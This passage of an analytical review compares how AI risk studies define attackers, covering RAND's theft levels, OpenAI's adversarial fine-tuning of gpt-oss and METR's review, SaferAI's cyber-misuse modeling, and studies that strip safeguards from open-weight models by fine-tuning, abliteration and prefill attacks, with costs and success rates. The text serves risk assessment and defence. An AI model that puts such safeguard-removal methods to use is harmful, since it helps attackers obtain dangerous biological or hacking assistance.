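RAND designed the levels to measure how well an attacker could obtain weights that a company is trying to keep secret. RAND left out models whose weights don't need protecting, and saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. It took no position on which models companies should release. It advised only that they consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

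With an open-weight model, the attacker can skip everything the 38 scores measure. An OC1 attacker can download the same file as an OC5 attacker, without bribes, zero-days or an agent inside the company. The two differ in what they can do with the weights afterward, which the definitions barely cover. The definitions list skills in hacking, intelligence gathering and physical operations, but omit machine-learning skill, training data and knowledge of a field such as biology.

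RAND had little reason to include these, because it considered a stolen model easy to misuse. An attacker would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Nevo added in the interview that the attacker would also need some understanding of machine learning, and could fine-tune away the model's safeguards. This fairly describes what it takes to run a model or remove its refusals, but capability training requires more.

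*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy. The developer argued that people with low to medium resources would probably gain the most help from its model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It considered these people unlikely to pose as great a theft threat as an OC3 group, so it chose protection roughly equivalent to SL2. This reasoning may hold for a closed model, but if the developer published the weights, these people would no longer have to steal them.

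The budgets and staff numbers could still be useful for open-weight models, since money, time and people matter for both fine-tuning and theft, and researchers later applied the levels to misuse. But the boundaries between levels would need new evidence, because RAND's experts judged what $10,000 could achieve against a company's defenses, not in fine-tuning.

### The same levels in 2026

RAND itself used the levels again in July 2026, in a study of how companies could protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five definitions unchanged, including the budgets and staff numbers. They kept 38 methods of attack, adapting some, and added six, including reading employees' screens over their shoulders and coaxing information out of employees in conversation. Twenty experts took part,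 ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely.

An attacker's chances depend heavily on the target. In 2024, attackers at OC1 and OC2 scored 1 for every method that involved recruiting, pressuring or planting people inside a company. In 2026, experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level. An employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation or a conference talk, while stealing weights requires copying an enormous file. Attacks through outside software a company relies on also scored highly at all levels in 2026, although amateurs had scored 1 for them in 2024. Some of the difference may come from the scoring method, because the 2026 study combined experts' yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5.

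Stealing an insight and using it can take very different resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a method for training a model is of little use to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. They are more concerned about techniques that take few resources and improve a model after its initial training, such as better ways to fine-tune it. A small team or even one person could use these to make a publicly available model more capable, even if they could not train a new one.

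## OpenAI's single well-resourced attacker and METR's review, 2025

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI simulated one strong attacker and no weaker ones. Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final version of the model to be as capable as they could make it in dangerous areas of biology and in hacking. They reasoned that if a team with excellent tools and a large budget can't make the model dangerous, a hobbyist can't either.

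OpenAI assesses severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that includes a threshold called High. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model stayed below High in both fields. OpenAI then published the weights.

### What the attacker has

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers or completed tasks. The attacker can collect training data relevant to the harm and has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars to spend on GPUs, the chips that run AI training. But the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Excluding anyone who could build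 one is reasonable, because they would gain little from the release.

The definition is more precise than "well-resourced", but a seven-figure budget could mean $1 million or $9 million, a range that runs from RAND's maximum for OC3 nearly to its maximum for OC4. The budget covers only GPU time, so the engineers and biologists would cost extra. The definition also doesn't specify the team's size or how long it has.

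The simulated attacker was better equipped than the definition suggests. Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They also had training data from OpenAI's Deep Research product and internal biology datasets, one of which OpenAI had created with the biosecurity specialists Gryphon Scientific. An outside team with a few million dollars probably couldn't have bought all this, but overestimating the attacker's resources is better than underestimating them in a worst-case estimate.

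### Biology: most of the gain came early

The biology training had three parts. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general science scores. They also trained it to search the web while working on a question. Finally, they added biology material, some of it meant to teach the model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts.

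OpenAI used four main tests. One covers tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by working in a field. Another, built with Gryphon Scientific, has long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors in published laboratory protocols. In TroubleshootingBench, it does the same with protocols that scientists have used themselves and that aren't online. The table gives scores in percent.

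| Test | Released gpt-oss | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | Best other open-weight model | OpenAI o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
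| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Refusal removal alone accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, all of the improvement came with browsing. The extra biology training, for which an attacker would most need expert data, added 0.3 to 4.6 points per test. Some of these differences may be noise, since Wallace and colleagues warn that the margins of error on some tests are several points wide.

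The study had only one attacker tier, but its results are relevant to other tiers. On these tests, someone who removed the refusals and gave the model a good search tool would have got most of the performance that OpenAI's team got. Other people have removed refusals from other models far more cheaply. The released gpt-oss could already use a browsing tool, though OpenAI's extra training made it better at browsing.

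The tests use different kinds of expert baseline. The 80 percent for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent, according to OpenAI, and every model beat that. So whether gpt-oss outperforms experts on tacit knowledge depends on the baseline. On the two troubleshooting tests, no model reached the baseline.

OpenAI's closed model o3 was the main comparison, because OpenAI had already judged it to be below High. Wallace and colleagues write that the modified gpt-oss scored a point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests, but their figure shows it about a point behind o3 on tacit knowledge too. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

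Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to assess marginal risk. They did not fine-tune the rival models or give them browsing, so the comparison favors gpt-oss. If a rival still matches it, the release probably adds little risk. On three of the tests, at least one rival beat the released or modified gpt-oss or scored within a few points of it. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both versions of gpt-oss scored significantly higher than every rival. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

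The same shortcut means the rivals' scores understate how dangerous those models could become, since nobody in the study tried to find their worst case. Two of them, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing.

### Cybersecurity: training barely helped

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack.

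Training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI. Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain why the biology methods did little here. The released model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The modified model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and what it found online helped it make progress in only 4 percent. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools and abandoned working approaches too early. Three other methods of improving the model's performance each added at most four points.

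An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results, where *k* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that one attempt succeeds and α a measure of how independent the attempts are:

success rate = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would have a 77 percent chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps making the same mistakes, it would need 196 attempts to have the same 77 percent chance. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching 75 percent on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts.

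Whether 367 attempts are practical depends on the attacker and the target. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make that many when searching for flaws in open-source code, because it can work unobserved on its own machines. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts could expose the attacker. OpenAI's main results give the success rate on 12 attempts, which is closer to what an attacker could risk on a live network.

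### Expert modifiers, novice users

A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, toward creating known biological threats. But the attacker in the study is an expert team with a seven-figure computing budget, and a novice by definition couldn't do what this team does.

If an expert team modifies a model and redistributes it to novices, it makes sense to assume the team has great resources while asking how much the modified model would help a novice. Wallace and colleagues rely on a simpler argument. A novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their datasets, so using them helps estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

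No novices took part, however. The tests measure how well the model answers questions, not whether a beginner would know what to ask, recognize a wrong answer or manage the laboratory work, so a novice might get much less from the model than its scores suggest. But a model that does worse than experts could still greatly help someone who knows almost nothing. The modified gpt-oss scored 28.2 percent on ProtocolQA, against 42 percent for the median expert. Without a score for novices, it's hard to tell how much the model would help them.

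In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do. The same organization could easily both modify the model and use it, and a simulated expert team is a natural stand-in for both roles.

OpenAI tested the model alone, but an advanced attacker has staff who can step in when the model wastes time on a slow command or drops a promising approach, the failures that held gpt-oss back. OpenAI also ran a version of the cyber ranges that gave the model a rough plan of attack, which a skilled operator could supply. The results are unclear, because Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The model card covers the final release and the study a slightly earlier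 version, which may explain the difference.

### When the strongest attacker sets a limit for the rest

The argument for testing only a strong attacker rests on an inequality. Let C(*A*) be the most dangerous capability that attacker *A* can get out of the model. If a strong attacker *S* has at least as much of every resource as a weaker attacker *W*, then *S* can copy anything *W* does, so C(*W*) ≤ C(*S*). If C(*S*) is below the danger threshold, C(*W*) must be too. One test with *S* therefore covers every weaker attacker, and the assessor doesn't have to define the boundary between a hobbyist and an organized group.

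Assessors can't observe C(*S*). They observe only the results of the attacks they tried, and a better attack may exist. In the model card, OpenAI describes the model's hacking scores as probable lower bounds on what it can do. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have raised their scores, including more varied training data, more elaborate tools and further pre-training (the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text). One outside reviewer urged OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best one. OpenAI declined because it had tried similar methods on some tests and expected little more from them.

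A wide margin makes up for some of this. The full biology training changed the ProtocolQA score by only 1.7 points and left the model about 26 points short of the expert baseline, so a somewhat better attack would be unlikely to close the gap. The model's score of zero on all the cyber ranges is also reassuring, at least for fully automated attacks in 2025. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be only slightly below High, and the modified gpt-oss scored within about a point of it on two of the four biology tests.

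The inequality also requires the strong attacker to be at least as well equipped in every respect. OpenAI's team surely had more computing power and machine-learning skill than almost anyone who might attack the model, but it may not have had better data. Its hacking exercises included no real zero-days, which intelligence agencies and some criminal groups have. A microbiologist with years of unpublished laboratory notes might also have information that OpenAI's biology datasets lacked. The test doesn't strictly cover such attackers, even though they are weaker than OpenAI in most ways.

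The limit also doesn't apply to attackers stronger than the one in the study. The clearest example is an attacker who can do further pre-training, which the study didn't attempt. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, and someone with enough computing power could put it back. Wallace and colleagues found a hint that this wouldn't achieve much, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction, did about as well on biology once they had removed its refusals. They still list further pre-training as a possible source of gains.

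The limit can also stop holding over time, because attackers keep their copies of the weights while the tools for improving them get better. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. An attacker could use a newer model to write training data for gpt-oss or to direct its work. Most would probably switch to a newer open-weight model instead, so the age of the test matters less for gpt-oss itself than for anyone applying its result to later releases.

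The biggest limitation of testing with a single strong attacker is that a bad result doesn't show how many others could produce the same danger. If the modified gpt-oss had crossed the High threshold, OpenAI would have learned that a team like its own could make the model dangerous, but not whether a graduate student could do so with $500. A danger that only a handful of companies can produce is very different from one that thousands of people can. Wallace and colleagues did ask how easily others could repeat their methods after the release, but their experiments varied the training and not the budget, so the scores for each stage of biology training are the closest thing to an answer.

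### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published its account of the review in October 2025.

In its review, METR could recommend only those improvements to the training and tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It initially saw an early draft of the study with results for o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, along with details of the training data and transcripts of the tests. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, although at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft and the published study.

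METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, two of which concerned ProtocolQA. METR considered this test especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline. Errors in a test matter more when a model's rating depends heavily on it. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA and for training data that resembled it more closely, and OpenAI provided both. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

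METR also asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment and, later, that it has internal thresholds for biology that it set in advance. It did not disclose these thresholds or the reasons for them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 and below experts on certain tests, but they can't check how far it was from High.

OpenAI's and METR's counts of the METR recommendations that OpenAI adopted differ by one. METR writes that OpenAI reported incorporating 9 of the 17, but METR's own table lists 8: 5 of 7 on training and other ways of drawing out the model's abilities, 2 of 6 on additional tests, 0 of 1 on safeguards and 1 of 3 on other information. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted the recommendation about criteria for High, which METR classes as partially addressed and leaves out of its total. In the model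 card, which combines all three reviewers' recommendations, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

METR also urgently asked OpenAI to clarify how much computing power, machine-learning skill and data it assumed low-resource attackers would have. METR counts this request as implemented and points to the published study's definition of the attacker, but that definition describes someone with strong infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget. The model card also lists the request as fulfilled, while leaving cost estimates for later. OpenAI says little about what an attacker with, say, $10,000 could do, beyond remarking that a novice couldn't have assembled some of the data.

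METR mentions actors with more resources than the simulated attacker only in a footnote, where it notes that OpenAI hadn't asked it to consider them. It gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining of gpt-oss and then releases the new weights for others to build on. The start-up would not intend any harm, but it might have more biologists than OpenAI's team, data from its own laboratory and a commercial reason to spend heavily on the skills that worry assessors. Anyone could then download the retrained model, including the novices the High threshold covers.

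## RAND's levels applied to people who misuse AI, December 2025

OpenAI's test did not establish what an attacker with $10,000 could do with a released model. RAND's scale already included an attacker with that budget at OC2, but RAND had estimated only how well such a person could steal weights. In December 2025, the AI-risk organization SaferAI used RAND's five levels to label people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and estimated the damage each would cause with and without AI.

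They used existing classifications where they could, to make the method easy to repeat. They also had few alternatives. Eight months later, Zhang still knew of no standard way to analyze attackers across both hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

### From theft to misuse, item by item

Money, staff and time carry over most easily, but thieves and modifiers use them differently. A thief might spend $10,000 on an exploit, while a modifier would spend it on computing time and training data. Time is also more useful to the modifier, who can work unwatched on a downloaded copy at home, while a thief inside a company's network risks discovery every day.

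RAND's skill criteria are a poor fit for people who misuse AI, because they cover hacking but not machine learning or biology. An engineer who fine-tunes models might know nothing about breaking into networks, and so rank no higher than OC1 for skill, despite being much better prepared to alter a model. The criteria still describe users fairly well if the harm is a cyberattack.

Existing infrastructure has a similar problem. Hacking infrastructure helps a user attack a victim, but someone modifying a model needs chips suited to AI training. A criminal group could control thousands of hijacked home computers and still lack the hardware to train a large model.

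Once anyone can download a model's weights, an attacker no longer needs access to the AI company. The disgruntled employee whom RAND placed at OC3 would therefore drop to whatever level their money and skill justified. Access to the victim can still matter. A bank employee who uses AI to rob the bank, for example, already has access that an outside gang would have to gain.

SaferAI avoided the worst of these problems by studying only cyberattacks, where RAND's skill item is still relevant. None of its nine scenarios involves an insider, so its OC3 covers only criminal groups.

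### From operations to actors

RAND's levels describe operations, but Murray and colleagues needed to count attackers, so they defined an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 but no higher.

Their typical ransomware group has about ten people and $1 million, the same figures RAND gives for a single OC3 operation. But they estimate that the group attempts 200 attacks a year, each taking about five days of one person's work. They cite a running cost of at least $100,000 a month for some ransomware groups. At that rate, each attempt would cost $6,000, which is within RAND's budget for OC2. A reader who took "OC3" in RAND's sense would therefore expect a much bigger effort against each victim than these estimates imply.

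### Nine scenarios and one formula

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.

| Level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing emails, then altering an invoice to redirect the payment | Small and midsize businesses, regional banks |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords and threatening to publish it | Organizations with sensitive data, such as law firms |
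| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and midsize businesses |
| OC3 | Flooding an online service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and midsize businesses |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage that cuts off electricity | A regional utility |
| OC4 | Sabotage that cuts off electricity | A major utility serving several states |
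| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | A large aerospace and weapons contractor |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate the economic damage worldwide in a year:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

AI might increase the damage through any of the four factors. It could draw in new attackers, let existing ones attack more often, make attacks succeed more often, or make each successful attack more harmful.

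### One scenario in numbers

The OC3 ransomware scenario for smaller businesses is the only one that human experts also estimated. The attackers exploit a known flaw in an internet-connected system, steal the victim's data and encrypt what is left. They then demand money to unlock the files and keep the stolen data private. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

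Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI. They started with about 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks with software from a larger ransomware operator, and assumed that about 200 are ten-person OC3 groups. They narrowed these to the 40 percent that target businesses of this size, then to the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then to the 29 percent of the remainder that get in by exploiting a flaw. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

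They had three estimates of how many attacks a group attempts each year. They got 150 from the staff's working time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the number of payouts needed to keep a team motivated, and they settled on 200. The two higher estimates assumed that about 10 percent of attacks succeed, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4 percent, which would have raised the estimate from past successes to about 550.

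The 6.4 percent comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving to other machines. A group has to succeed at all of them. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, an average that includes the 70 percent of victims who don't pay. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the total is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

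To add AI, Murray and colleagues defined its capability using two tests of hacking skill: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which is based on real flaws that companies paid people to report. They made one estimate for the best AI of October 2025 and another for an AI that could reliably do every task on both tests. The table shows the most likely value for each factor. The values with AI come from simulated experts.

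| Factor | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
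| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

No step improves by more than 17 percentage points, but the gains multiply across steps. If the other four steps stay as they were, the chance of a successful attack rises from 6.4 percent to about 10 percent with the AI of 2025 and 13 percent with the stronger AI. More groups would also make more attempts, so the number of successful attacks would grow from about 130 a year to 270 with the AI of 2025 and 590 with the stronger AI.

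This calculation shows only how the gains build up. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values from several uncertain experts isn't statistically sound, so they drew 100,000 random samples from the experts' ranges. The most likely total in these samples was $103 million a year with the AI of 2025 and $196 million with the stronger AI. The $103 million can't be compared with the earlier figure of $102 million without AI, because that figure is a simple product. With the AI of 2025, the middle 90 percent of samples ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

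### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this scenario, and nine agreed to take part. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. In each round, each expert gave 50 sets of numbers, one for every combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence in that range.

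The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of groups. Some expected AI to bring in newcomers who lacked technical skill. Others pointed to barriers that AI can't remove. For example, the ransomware operator LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognize the group's name. The task also seemed difficult. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

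Repeating this for nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using simulated panels in place of human ones because language models have done reasonably well at forecasting, and because simulated panels are cheap, fast and easy for others to rerun and audit.

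Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with human experts in only one scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total damage were much higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, the totals for those scenarios are too low. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because one model playing five roles doesn't provide five independent opinions.

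### Which attackers gain most

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose most for amateur phishing at OC1, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write personalized emails and research the people receiving them. Estimated damage fell for OC5 espionage and for OC3 ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped either weaker or stronger attackers more.

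The two decreases are probably due in part to the method. The baseline ranges for some factors were wide and lopsided, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the average even when they expected AI to make little difference. The simulated experts also argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but acknowledged that an OC5 team could limit such problems.

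The lack of a pattern is also only weak evidence that all tiers gain about equally, because OC1 and OC5 have one scenario each and every level has its own kinds of attack and target. If AI helps phishing more than espionage, the reason could be the attackers' resources, or that AI is better at writing emails than at evading a weapons contractor's defenses. To separate these explanations, an assessor would have to compare several tiers carrying out the same attack on the same target.

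The choice of scenarios also affects the results. Murray and colleagues included only those where they expected AI to help noticeably, so an increase in seven of nine is less surprising than it seems. They also dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, but an assessor who uses tiers would especially want to know if AI made such an attack possible. The method handles this case poorly because it multiplies the number of attacks that occur without AI, which here is zero.

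The paired scenarios test a milder version of the same idea, that AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. This was mostly not the case for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking smaller businesses grew while the number attacking large companies barely changed. The results for electricity were mixed. Stronger AI drew relatively more attackers to the major utility, but successful attacks on it grew less than those on the regional one.

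Some of the human experts thought AI could help weaker OC3 groups run malicious code and spread through a network but would do little for the best ones. Others replied that any established OC3 group already has the necessary skill. If the first view is right, AI would narrow the gaps between OC3 groups, and a single average for the tier would not show this.

There is little to check these findings against. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models how AI could help attackers build self-spreading malware like WannaCry, notes that few published models explain how AI hacking skills might cause harm.

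### What the estimates leave out

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as ranking which risks to address first.

Even those comparisons assume that attackers and defenders stay the same. In a discussion of SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the same work, one critic objected that very profitable attacks would attract more attackers, while heavy losses would push victims to improve their defenses. The critic thought experts might do better if asked directly about total damage. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that estimating each factor separately shows where the risk comes from. But they agreed that treating attackers and defenders as fixed was probably the method's biggest drawback, and they hadn't yet tested the method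 against asking experts for total damage.

The study also covers AI misuse in general, not released weights in particular. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, whether by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Under this assumption, removing refusals requires no resources at any level, and no attacker trains a model to add abilities. They suggest that later versions could include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. For an open-weight model, that chance might be close to 100 percent at every level for abilities the model already has, but it could differ greatly between levels for abilities that someone would have to add.

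Their baseline is also a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. They call the difference from this baseline marginal risk, but it is closer to uplift, because the baseline excludes similar models that attackers could already download.

The estimates for the AI of 2025 quickly became outdated. In the scenario of an attack on a major utility, the simulated experts consistently reasoned that AI couldn't yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. Reports of GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox came only a year later.

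The OC2 password-theft scenario comes closest to the case where one person modifies a model and another uses it. The thief's work ends when the passwords go up for sale, but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them in an attack. Murray and colleagues could estimate that later harm only roughly, and they suggest linking it to the OC3 ransomware scenario. An assessor could link the modifier and the users of a redistributed model in the same way, giving each a separate level.

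## What attacks on open-weight models have required in money, time and skill, 2023 to 2026

SaferAI assumed in its estimates that every attacker has unrestricted use of a model. Since 2023, researchers have tested how hard that is to get by attacking released models themselves and recording what the attacks required. Most early studies reported a price, a number of GPU-hours or a number of training examples, but few described the attacker they assumed.

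### Prices without attackers

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used one GPU to undo safety training in which Meta had invested heavily. The attack worked even on the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

Another early study, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), put the cost of the same result at under $245 for GPT-4, a closed model, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning accounted for about $63, and the largest item was $135 for writing harmful prompts. Undergraduate research assistants had written them, and at $17 an hour their work would have cost only about $17, so the cost of this step varied eightfold depending on who was assumed to do it. Students could also make the data, unlike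 some of the biology datasets that OpenAI used for capability training.

The lowest figure comes from an experiment cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), in which ten examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough to compromise a model's safety training through OpenAI's service. This figure covers only the fee, so it can't be compared directly with the $245.

Computing time fell quickly too. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing safety training from a model of a given quality took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and only minutes in 2024. The trend is probably right, but the 2022 figure is scaled up from the 24 GPU-hours that an ordinary fine-tuning project, published in 2023, needed for a smaller model, rather than measured from an attack. Even the highest estimate is a tiny fraction of the more than 100 GPU-years it took to train one of the models compared.

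Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, use small non-state groups that want to carry out chemical attacks as an example of an attacker. They assume these groups differ in how much each expects to gain from an attack after its costs. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the costs for all of them, so some groups that would have held back go ahead. Defenders also benefit from cheaper fine-tuning, and Chan and colleagues didn't think the models of 2023 helped much with chemical weapons. But if they are right about the direction of the effect, attackers can cross a tier boundary without becoming richer or more skilled, because attacks that were beyond their tier now cost less.

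They also describe how volunteers could share the cost, either by training a model together on machines in different places or by fine-tuning copies separately for different skills and merging them. A tier defined as one person with $1,000 would not cover ten hobbyists who know one another and have $1,000 each, a group that might be classed as a "club" in STIX.

Casper and colleagues report that by 2026 people had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. A good safeguard might therefore stop a hobbyist but only delay an organized group.

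### Ten hours of an expert's time

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, published in April 2026, reports that an expert attacked a large model from Moonshot AI with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The share of harmful requests that the model refused on a standard test fell from 100 percent to 5 percent.

The money was a hobbyist's, but the skill was not.

On RAND's scale, the attack would look like the work of an amateur (OC1), even though an expert carried it out. One person did it for less than OC1's $1,000 maximum and in less than the several days OC1 allows, and the skill requirement doesn't cover machine learning. If someone without the skill hired the expert for ten hours at $100 an hour, that would add $1,000 to a computing cost of at most $500. The total, close to $1,500, would put the attack at OC2. The same attack can therefore be rated OC1 or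 OC2, depending on whether the attacker already has the skill or has to pay for it.

An expert needed ten hours for the attack, which may be a poor guide to how long anyone else would need. A beginner might have to study for weeks first, or might find a tool that automates most of the attack and finish in an afternoon. To draw a boundary by skill, an assessor would need to know how quickly the time rises as skill falls, and can't learn that from one expert's attack on one model.

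The result measures the model's willingness to answer, and a model that answers 95 percent of harmful requests may answer many of them badly. The $500 figure therefore doesn't contradict the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's simulated attacker, which also covered capability training.

### Attacks that need no training

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Abliteration changes the weights without any training, and prefilling leaves them unchanged. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this.

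*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefilling so far. It tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 models from six providers. The main test used 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each kind of opening had five variants, which gave an attacker 115 attempts per request.

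Every model tested was vulnerable. For most of six large recent models, the best single kind of opening got harmful answers to more than 90 percent of requests, though the figure for GLM-4.7 was 74 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking was above 90 percent, even though it was among the models most likely to refuse when asked normally. When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked, the success rate was close to 100 percent for nearly all the models and 75 percent for the most resistant one. Larger models were generally no harder to attack than smaller ones.

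Struppek and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two AI graders agreed that it gave strong help. This rule is fairly strict, but an AI grader can't tell whether a recipe would work in a laboratory, so the scores measure how many requests the model would help with, not how good the help was.

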